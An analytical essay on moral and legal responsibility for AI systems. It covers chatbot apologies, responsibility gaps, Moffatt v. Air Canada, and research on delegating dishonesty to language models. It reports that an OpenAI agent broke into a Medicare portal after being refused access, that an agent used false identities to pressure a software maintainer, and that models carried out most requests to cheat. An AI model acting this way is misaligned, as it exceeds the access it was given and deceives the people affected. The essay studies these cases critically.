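Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people can be conscientious moral agents despite their difficulty with some tests of understanding others. People with psychopathy may show the opposite pattern, able to judge what others believe but disregarding their claims. If conscience depended on empathy and autistic people lacked empathy, they would be as indifferent to other people as psychopaths seem to be, and they aren't. Kennett took this to favour Kant, who based morality on reason, over Hume, who based it on feeling.

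Critics reject the picture of autism behind this argument. Many autistic people do empathise, so their conscientiousness isn't evidence that a conscience can work without empathy, though it is still evidence that one can work without quick or accurate mind-reading. Critics also point out that when an autistic person and a non-autistic person misread each other, "deficit" accounts, which treat autism as a missing ability, attribute the whole failure to the autistic person.

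Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) describes a related objection to Strawson by the philosopher Jules Holroyd. Holroyd argues that because Strawson makes responsibility depend on a community's own practices, his theory is poorly suited to accommodate the standpoints of neurodivergent disabled people. If those practices treat them as outsiders, a theory that defers to the practices gives them little basis for a legitimate complaint. Exempting them from responsibility may not be merciful either, since on Strawson's own account, people will not reason with someone they regard with complete objectivity.

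Trouble with mind-reading can excuse someone for a particular failure without exempting him from responsibility altogether. Suppose an autistic clerk doesn't notice that a polite customer is upset. He has an excuse for not comforting her. If she then says, "I'm upset because you told me the wrong rule," he can see that she has a point, apologise and pay her. He needed to be told something that another clerk might have guessed, but he understands what she may demand of him. A swindler would have known from the start that she was upset, and telling him would change nothing. How people respond once someone has told them about a claim is therefore a much better guide to whether they are accountable than how often they guess it unprompted.

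Accountability still requires some theory of mind, at least for wrongs like deception. Lying usually means trying to give someone a false belief, so a being with no idea that others have beliefs couldn't understand what is wrong with lying. It also couldn't recognise the customer's message as a demand, since it would have no idea that she wanted anything. But the level required is low, far below what it takes to do well on tests of irony or faux pas.

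### Are chatbots like psychopaths?

Nerantzi mentions customer-service chatbots that detect anger in a customer's words and reply sympathetically. Like Abbott, they use the language of emotion without, as far as anyone can show, feeling any emotion. But Nerantzi argues that psychopaths, who are sentient, lack moral emotions because of an emotional impairment, whereas AI systems lack them because, as far as anyone knows, they feel nothing, which is Véliz's point.

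The comparison with psychopaths is useful mainly for testing whether our views are consistent. Courts generally hold psychopaths criminally responsible, so anyone who exempts AI systems because they lack moral emotions should ask whether the courts are right. If the courts are right, AI systems can't be excluded on that ground alone, though Nerantzi notes that there may be other grounds.

The analogy fails on motives. Nerantzi describes agents that rationally pursue a goal, like the perfectly selfish person of economics textbooks. A swindler wants the customer's money for himself, sees that she will lose by it and doesn't care. The refund chatbot has no obvious use for her £160, and it may never have represented her loss. The evidence on theory of mind also supports this contrast, because models have often correctly inferred what someone believed but failed to use that information until a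 tester reminded them. A chatbot that failed like this would be more like the clerk who missed a cue than like the swindler, provided that it took the customer's claim seriously once she had pointed it out.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argued that what counts morally about artificial agents is how they appear and perform, not whether they have mental states. In 2010, he argued that if morality depends on emotions, engineers could at most build robots that follow rules, and that such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. Rules also conflict, and a robot with only rules may have no good way to choose between them.

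In reply to this worry, he suggested that engineers might one day build "quasi-moral" robots, which would learn to appear to have emotions and be fully moral. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality relies on appearances too. The customer can't observe the clerk's regret directly any more than she can the chatbot's, so she judges the clerk's by his tone and actions.

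But people rely on these appearances because they take them as signs of something else. If the clerk's remorse turns out to be an act, the customer will feel cheated a second time. Coeckelbergh could answer that she discovers the act through further appearances, such as seeing the clerk do the same thing to the next customer. That is a good answer, but it means a convincing apology isn't enough, because the appearance has to hold up over time. Most chatbot apologies are never tested in this way.

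### Can a chatbot accept blame?

Strawson's remarks on forgiveness offer a standard for apologies. He says that someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that people might properly resent the attitude he showed, and repudiates that attitude for the future, or at least for the immediate future. To forgive him is to accept this and give up the resentment.

Suppose the chatbot answers the customer's complaint by saying, "You're right. I gave you the wrong rule, and I'm sorry." The words fit the first half of Strawson's description. To find out whether the chatbot is acknowledging anything, a tester could make a groundless complaint, such as demanding £180 for a machine she bought two years ago. If the chatbot apologises just as readily, it is responding to the complaint itself rather than to whether the complaint is justified. Some human clerks also apologise to everyone, and customers learn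 to ignore their apologies.

An apology should also be for the right thing. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews research on what language models can report about themselves. Models trained to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that tendency when asked, and one study found limited, highly unreliable introspection. So the customer would need other evidence before believing the chatbot's account of why it misled her.

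Repudiation is harder, because the apology affects only the chat in which it is made. It stays in the text that the model processes, so the chatbot will probably quote the correct rule to this customer for the rest of the chat. But a new chat starts without it, and the same model may be giving the false rule to dozens of other people while the chatbot apologises.

A dying man can apologise sincerely although he will have no chance to behave better, because something about him has changed and he would act differently if he recovered. The model's apology also comes from a conversation that then ends, but nothing has changed in the model or in the shop's instructions, which produced the false answer and will go on producing it. The apology therefore does not repudiate the false answer, though it may be useful to the customer, especially if £160 comes with it.

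Memory could change this, depending on what the system stores. If the chatbot notes only that this customer knows her rights, it has learned to be careful with her, which is what a swindler would learn. A note to check the policy before refusing anyone is much closer to accepting blame, provided that the chatbot wrote it because the complaint was valid and that it changes how the chatbot treats other customers with the same claim, even when the shop's instructions favour vouchers. It doesn't matter much that the note is only text, since people also write themselves reminders. An engineer could delete the note, but that isn't decisive, since a head injury can erase a person's good resolutions.

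Retraining usually lasts longer than a note, but it raises the question of who accepted the blame. Suppose the shop's engineers read the complaint and adjust the model until it stops giving the false rule. It is the engineers who understood the customer's demand. They could have used the same method to make the chatbot better at steering people towards vouchers. In Strawson's terms, they took the objective attitude towards the chatbot, treating it as something to train.

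Training doesn't by itself rule out uptake, because parents train children too. Uptake depends on whether the system's own assessment of the complaint contributed to the change. In an intermediate case, the chatbot might compare the complaint with the policy, conclude that the customer is right and write corrected answers, which the engineers then use as training examples. If it would have rejected a groundless complaint, its recognition of the customer's claim is part of the reason it now behaves differently. That would be a limited kind of uptake, even though engineers carried out the training.

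Fenoglio argues that making a commitment means holding a position among people who can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and bearing the consequences when they do. In his view, greater capability can't put an AI system in that position, so no test of its behaviour can show that it has made a commitment. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

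He is right that the refund chatbot doesn't have one now. If it promises a refund and doesn't pay, the customer claims the money from the shop. The shop could take away the chatbot's permission to make payments after a mistake and restore it after a month of good decisions, which would look like withdrawing an entitlement. But it is hard to say what the chatbot would lose unless it had something at stake.

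The view that standing depends only on position has the drawback that Holroyd finds in Strawson. An autistic man whose promises nobody takes seriously would have no standing to make them, although he understands what he promises and keeps his word. He can object that the others are mistaken about him and point to his abilities as evidence. A chatbot's abilities should count as evidence in the same way, but a chatbot that apologises to everyone and then repeats the false rule to the next customer has very little such evidence.

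## Who is responsible when an AI system does harm?

If the chatbot's apology repudiates nothing, the customer will probably look for a person to blame and may have trouble finding one. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of the shop. The manager who put the chatbot on the website didn't tell it to invent a rule about unopened goods. Nobody at the shop wrote the message or read it before the customer did.

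### The argument for a responsibility gap

People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's defects and an operator responsible for how he uses it, because each can know how the machine will behave. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that neither can fully predict a machine whose behaviour depends on what it has learned, so nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept the gap in responsibility. The refund chatbot fits Matthias's description, since nobody could list in advance what it will tell people.

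In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow considers in turn each party who might be responsible if an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets bombs soldiers who have surrendered.

1. The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a system that makes its own choices goes beyond what they built into it.
2. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to treat the killing as his.
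3. The weapon can't be responsible because nobody can punish it.

That leaves no one. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

An argument by elimination needs a complete list of candidates and a good reason to rule out each one. Sparrow's list leaves out organisations, such as an army or a shop, that might be moral agents in their own right. The reasons for ruling out the humans also concern one particular outcome, and apply less to the decision to deploy the machine.

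Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that philosophers have run several problems together:

- The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias and Sparrow describe, in which nobody is a fitting target of blame.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain what a system did and so can't explain their own part in it. A clerk who passes on the chatbot's decision can't tell the customer the reason for it.
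- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that use a system.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who could prevent a harm don't realise that this is their job, or lack the means or the motivation to do it.

A shop might have one of these gaps without the others. A manager who ignored fifty complaints about the chatbot is plainly to blame, but she may still not know why it gives the false rule. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems and the organisations around them so that each system responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and her own responsibility for it.

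In *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that many people want somebody to suffer for a harm, but a robot isn't a fitting target and its makers may not deserve to suffer either. He worries that people will then look for a scapegoat or lose trust in the law, although he notes that opponents of retribution might welcome the chance to move away from it. His argument depends only on people continuing to want retribution, whether or not it is justified.

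### Taking a risk with an unpredictable machine

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm by deciding whether to deploy it, even if he can't predict whom it will attack. The shop's manager is in the same position. Suppose the chatbot answers 5,000 refund questions a month, and in the shop's own tests 1% of its answers were false. The manager should expect about fifty false answers a month. She can't know which customers will get them, but that doesn't excuse her, just as it wouldn't excuse a baker who sold a batch of loaves knowing that a few contained glass.

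In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges defenders of the gap to say exactly when one arises, given that people can be responsible for knowingly running a risk, and why it would be bad. Suppose the shop tested the chatbot on thousands of questions without finding a false answer, and had staff check a sample of its chats every day. If it then misinforms one customer, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody is when a hidden defect makes a careful driver's brakes fail. The customer still needs her £160, but the shop can pay her even if nobody did wrong.

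Defenders of the gap can reply that this isn't like a brake failure. A clerk who told her the same thing to save the shop money would have lied, whereas the manager is at most careless. Replacing clerks with chatbots could therefore reduce how much blame anyone deserves without reducing the number of customers who lose money. But this reply works only if the chatbot did something like lying. If it is no more an agent than the brakes are, it didn't lie, and there is no gap in blame. The gap is most troubling for systems that fall between brakes and clerks, such as Semler's unfeeling robot, which might wrong somebody without deserving blame. It is still disputed whether any current system is like this.

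*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that existing practices can already deal with machines. It uses Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to argue that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that allows more than one response. A customer can criticise the chatbot's conduct, and someone can demand an explanation or restrict what it does. These responses help people decide what to do next, but they don't close the culpability gap. Bernáth's objection applies here too, because treating the chatbot as responsible can be useful even if it isn't responsible.

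Kiener (2022) accepts, for the sake of argument, that some gaps are real. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, he asks whether a person could close one just by taking responsibility, much as a patient makes surgery permissible just by consenting. Champagne and Tonkens had proposed that a commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this but argues that people can make themselves *answerable* for the harm, even after it has happened. The shop's owner could tell the customer, "This is mine to answer for." She would then owe the customer an explanation and a response to the complaint, but she still wouldn't deserve punishment for a mistake she couldn't have prevented. One limit is that taking responsibility is voluntary. If the owner stays silent and had no duty to speak up, the gap remains.

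In a real shop, many people may share responsibility for a chatbot's mistake. One company trains the model, another builds the chatbot, a manager writes its instructions and a shop assistant uploads last year's policy sheet. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations*, argue that language models make it worse, and that assigning responsibility requires looking at many agents, at many levels and in many interactions. For example, the old sheet might have been harmless if the manager hadn't told the chatbot to settle every claim itself, so she and the assistant could each blame the other. But responsibility doesn't have to disappear when it is spread out. The manager could have asked who kept the sheet up to date, and failing to ask is her own fault whatever the assistant did.

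### Do people blame machines?

People blame AI systems, at least in experiments that ask about blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each. Participants read cases adapted from real bail decisions, in which a person or an AI system either advised on the decision or made it, and rated that agent on eight notions of responsibility. They held humans and AI systems causally responsible to a similar degree, and blamed them similarly for the same task. But participants assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present duties and future conduct. They expected both humans and AI systems to justify their decisions.

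The similar blame ratings are hard to interpret, because "blame" can mean little more than causing something bad, as when people blame the weather. A second 2021 paper, by Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park, makes it less likely that this loose sense of "blame" fully explains the ratings. In two studies with 3,559 people, participants wanted to punish automated agents, although they didn't attribute mental states to them or think that punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution. Danaher predicted roughly this frustrated desire to punish.

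In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha reported three further studies with 1,153 people. Participants blamed designers and users more when they thought a system's decision was unfair or harmful, but these judgments had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. Their blame for the system depended on whether they thought a machine was a suitable target for blame. Whether the system could explain itself made no difference to how much blame anyone received. So even people who blame machines don't seem to judge them by what they did, the way they judge humans.

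It is less clear that blaming the machine protects the humans. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

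*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could punish decision-makers who had delegated a task to a person or a machine. Decision-makers escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated to a machine. Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

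These experiments differ in what the human did. The drivers in Awad's study were in the car and made a visible mistake, while the decision-makers in the laboratory had delegated the task. Distance may protect people from blame. If so, a manager who never sees the chats would be blamed less than a clerk who copies out the chatbot's answer. Most of the participants also judged simple or imaginary systems, and someone who has just argued with a chatbot that apologised to her might assign blame differently.

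### What the law decides without settling the philosophy

A court can order a company to pay without deciding whether its chatbot is a moral agent. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, has facts very similar to the coffee machine case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to another page on the site with the real rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

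Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

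The decision is based on fault. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He didn't need to find out who had been careless or why the chatbot gave the wrong rule, and the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. The case shows how the law can compensate someone for harm without settling who, if anyone, deserves moral blame. The decision is also a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) warned that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

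California has blocked one version of the airline's argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) gives a rationale that resembles Matthias's argument. Systems that learn can behave in ways their developers can't foresee, whereas liability often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and somebody's conduct was blameworthy. According to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), no court had yet tested the autonomy defence, so the law is largely preemptive.

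TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The final text doesn't go that far, since defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity. The Assembly's analysis gives the example of a car that accelerates into a pedestrian after a company skips safety tests on its navigation software. The pedestrian could win by showing that the testing was inadequate, regardless of what the software "decided". If the company had tested thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the failure, the pedestrian might lose a negligence claim.

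The law therefore stops defendants from using the excuse that an AI system acted by itself, but it doesn't guarantee that somebody is liable for every harm. Defendants may still be able to argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. Courts have to distinguish between these two arguments, which sound alike.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

The law could instead make the system itself legally responsible by treating it as a legal person, which can own property, make contracts and appear in court. A legal person need not be conscious; companies are legal persons. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. If the refund chatbot had its own fund, the customer could claim £160 from it without proving that anyone at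 the shop had been careless.

Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue for legal personhood in *AI Rights for Human Safety* on the grounds that capable AI systems would have reasons to cooperate with people if they had the right to hold property and make contracts. Such rights would partly answer Fenoglio's objection that a chatbot has nothing to lose when it breaks a promise. But this incentive works only for systems whose behaviour depends on what they stand to gain or lose over time, so a fine wouldn't deter a chatbot that forgets each conversation.

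Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the law might treat an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual. He thinks a decision may be impossible to trace to any particular human, because several people own different parts of the system and its effective design changes from one request to the next. For now, he holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for it. His general principle is that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, so the end user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain. In the shop's case, that would make the customer largely responsible for believing the chatbot. Rivers instead held the company responsible in Moffatt's case, which seems fairer when the company knows far more about the system than its customers do.

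Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the people*, warn that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. If the shop gave its chatbot a fund of £50, the customer could win her case and still be £110 short. Lawmakers could require a larger fund or insurance, but they could require the same insurance of the shop without making the chatbot a legal person. The public also seems uneasy about the idea. Participants in Lima and colleagues' punishment studies wanted to punish automated agents but were unwilling to let them have assets, without which they could not pay a fine. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

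Legal personhood would at best solve the compensation problem. It wouldn't make the chatbot blameworthy, because legal status doesn't give it a conscience. Personhood is most useful for a system that operates for years with no identifiable owner, but the refund chatbot has an owner who can pay compensation.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began with ordinary requests for data and broke in after being refused some information. It reached non-public files, including internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

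Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a chronology based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. The dates are in Australian time, which is why some reports put the breach on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew and did |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. |
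| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline. |
| 17 September | They brief the responsible minister's advisers. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out. |
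| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public. |

OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September and announced an Australian task force. A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon opened with an apology and said that the company should have handled its responsibilities better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he attributed the delay to staff wanting to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had contacted ministers,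 he said people had thought of it as "a technical situation" and accepted that this wasn't good enough.

Kwon did what Kiener describes. Nobody has suggested that he personally caused the breach, but he made himself answerable for it by giving reasons and letting politicians reject them. He also went further than the refund chatbot could by telling the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and would notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. The company had already alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. These steps are some evidence that OpenAI has repudiated its earlier conduct, although it had strong commercial reasons to take them.

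There is no responsibility gap for the delay, because people at OpenAI controlled when to disclose the breach and whom to tell. Somebody there knew about it by 12 August, and the company waited another 29 days before sending an email to a general inbox. Wanting more facts may reduce the blame for the first few days, but not for a month. The Australian side is responsible for some of the later delay, since nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

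Responsibility for the breach itself is harder to assign. As far as anyone has disclosed, no human told the agent to break in or knew in June that it had. Following Himmelreich, one would examine the decision to run the agent. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had given it a research task on the open internet. The monitoring OpenAI added later suggests that it could have caught such behaviour sooner, but whether it should have known that the monitoring was needed depends on what its staff had already seen agents do. OpenAI's agents did not attack the software company Hugging Face until July, too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI told the inquiry that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Staff were reckless if they had noticed earlier break-ins and carried on, but if they had looked properly and found no sign of the danger, part of the culpability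 gap may be real.

Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent did get past a refusal, but it may have processed the refusal like any other obstacle rather than as a prohibition. To judge whether it disregarded a moral reason, researchers would need to vary the refusal, for example by replacing an error message with a plain statement that the files were private, and see whether the agent stopped. Even if it understood the statement and carried on, philosophers haven't settled the questions about consciousness and blame that this would raise. OpenAI could be held to account for the delay without settling those questions.

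Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that it is unclear whether the AI agent's access broke Australian law at the time. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The absence of a prosecution is therefore poor evidence that nobody broke the law.

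On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the incident, but did not publish the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. This leaves a gap in public accountability, because Australians can't check what the review found about OpenAI or their own agencies.

One recommendation is to consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the offence would apply when a company is responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A company that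 had taken every reasonable step would still have a defence, so the offence would punish only carelessness.

The review also recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that they could currently choose whether to tell anyone about such incidents. A deadline would address the active responsibility gap because somebody at the company would have to report the incident and would know by when. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, he didn't answer directly.

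## How do these gaps affect people's misuse of persuasive AI?

In the refund case so far, nobody at the shop wanted the chatbot to lie. Suppose instead that the manager writes the false rule into its instructions because refunds reduce her bonus. She is clearly to blame, since she knew the rule was false and chose to use it. But with the chatbot, she no longer needs a clerk who is willing to tell the lie for her.

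### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A shop may use a chatbot to talk customers out of refunds. If the chatbot tells a customer that she can have £180 back in ten days or a £200 voucher now, it persuades her honestly, because both offers are real and she can compare them. Deception gives someone a false belief, and the chatbot would deceive her by falsely saying that refunds cover only unopened goods. Manipulation changes what someone does by bypassing her judgment instead of informing it. The chatbot could do this without saying anything false, for instance by making a tired customer explain her problem repeatedly until she gives up.

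The chatbot's line about other customers preferring the voucher is harder to classify, because it may be literally true if the chatbot told all of them the same false rule. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a way that distorts their decisions.

People misuse a persuasive system when they use it to manipulate or deceive others, but a system can also manipulate people without being asked to. According to the Commission, it might learn this from training text that contains a lot of manipulation, or because manipulative replies get better ratings from the people who help train it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting its code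 while it was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. However, the institute had switched off some safety filters and couldn't tell how far the agent took the situation to be real.

Many cases fall between these, because people can ask for a result without saying how to get it. The manager might tell the chatbot only to keep refund costs down, and leave it to find out that giving customers false rules works.

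### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of vagueness makes people more dishonest. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others gave instructions in one of three ways to a simple program that reported for them.

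| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Typing in each roll themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as those in the table.

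The dial results slightly overstate how dishonest people were, because the researchers counted six of its seven settings as cheating, including the one just a notch below full accuracy. But the pattern also held when they compared the size of the reported numbers. The researchers hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, because a rule such as "if it's a three, report a six" states the lie explicitly. Perhaps writing that rule once is easier than repeatedly looking at a three and typing "six".

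In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human helper and a language model. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and they asked people for it about as often as they asked models. Some only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who left the decision to the helper but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

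People and models differed much more in how they responded. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and 975 other people, who earned more for following them. They also ran a version in which cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

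In the die task, 55 of the 390 people asked a model to cheat as much as possible. At those rates, human helpers would have carried out 14 to 22 of these requests, and GPT-4o would have carried out 54. The researchers also gave each kind of helper the instructions written for the other. The models still complied and many human helpers still refused, so the difference wasn't due to how people phrased their instructions for each kind of helper.

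Human helpers probably refuse less often at work than they did in the experiment, where refusing a stranger cost them a few cents. A clerk who refuses his manager may lose his job, and the manager can look for a clerk who won't object. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who had to choose someone to divide money for them tended to choose whoever gave the least away. Köbis and colleagues found that people who could see each helper's record similarly preferred dishonest helpers, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

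Delegation can also make people behave better. The paper that describes Hamman's experiment found this in its own game, where a group has to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. People there may have wanted an agent that would keep contributing when they were tempted to stop. The manager's position is closer to that of players in the die task, who have no such reason to be good because honesty only costs them money.

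A human accomplice may also confess out of guilt, or refuse for fear of prosecution. The manager doesn't have to worry about either with a chatbot, but Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An instruction to state a false rule would be hard to explain away in court. But someone has to look for the instruction first, and a customer who believes the rule has no reason to complain.

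### Keeping one's distance

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people avoid applying a moral standard they accept to their own conduct. They may give the act a harmless name or leave someone else to carry it out. The manager who asks the chatbot to "keep refund costs down" does both. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term *moral outsourcing* for shifting responsibility for an ethical decision onto something else, usually an algorithm. If the manager later says that the chatbot came up with the false rule, she is shifting the blame to it after already leaving it to tell the lie.

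Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions lead to cheating because they let people avoid the discomfort of telling a machine to lie. The honesty rates fit this explanation very well. Their other evidence is less clear. They asked participants about their moral emotions and found no pattern they could interpret. They also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated with either kind of instruction. In the later studies, 74% of people said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

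Many of these people used an excuse when the experiment supplied one, though they don't seem to have looked for one. If people generally behave this way, the design of the controls matters a good deal. Instead of offering a dial for refund costs, a shop's software could have the manager approve the exact rule that the chatbot will give customers. She would then have to read the rule before approving it, though she could still approve a false one.

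Disapproval from others may not discourage delegation either. In the experiments on blame, people who had delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated to a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when the other person had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over by chance. Participants mostly considered open delegation appropriate. That study tested sharing and cooperation, and people might be less tolerant of someone who had delegated a fraud.

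### Can trained refusals replace a conscience?

Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests. If the refund chatbot refused to lie about a rule, it would protect the customer from that lie as well as an honest clerk would, whether or not it felt anything.

Köbis and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard by adding a reminder to the requests for full cheating. One version said in general terms that dishonesty and harm are wrong, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a third banned misreporting outright. They placed each version either in the background instructions that a business or developer normally writes or at the end of the user's own message, which made six combinations.

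GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly refused to cheat under all six combinations. In the die task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still cheated in most runs unless the user's message ended with an outright ban. In the tax task, most of the other reminders at the end of the user's message also worked, except with Llama.

A person who has thought about why dishonesty is wrong shouldn't need to be told that this includes lying about dice rolls. Models that ignore the general principle but obey the specific ban seem to be following an order, which is moral performance at best. The tax results favour the models more, because they cheated less when cheating took money from a charity, as a system that responded to moral reasons would. But a system might also behave this way because its training text is full of warnings about tax evasion, which is roughly the researchers' suggested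 explanation. One could also argue that a model does no great wrong by inflating die rolls in a game with no visible victim.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the newer three were harder to restrain because developers had trained them more heavily to please users. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest delegation will increase for the same reason. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and developers can change how a model responds to such requests with each version, so researchers would need to test 2026 models to learn their refusal rates.

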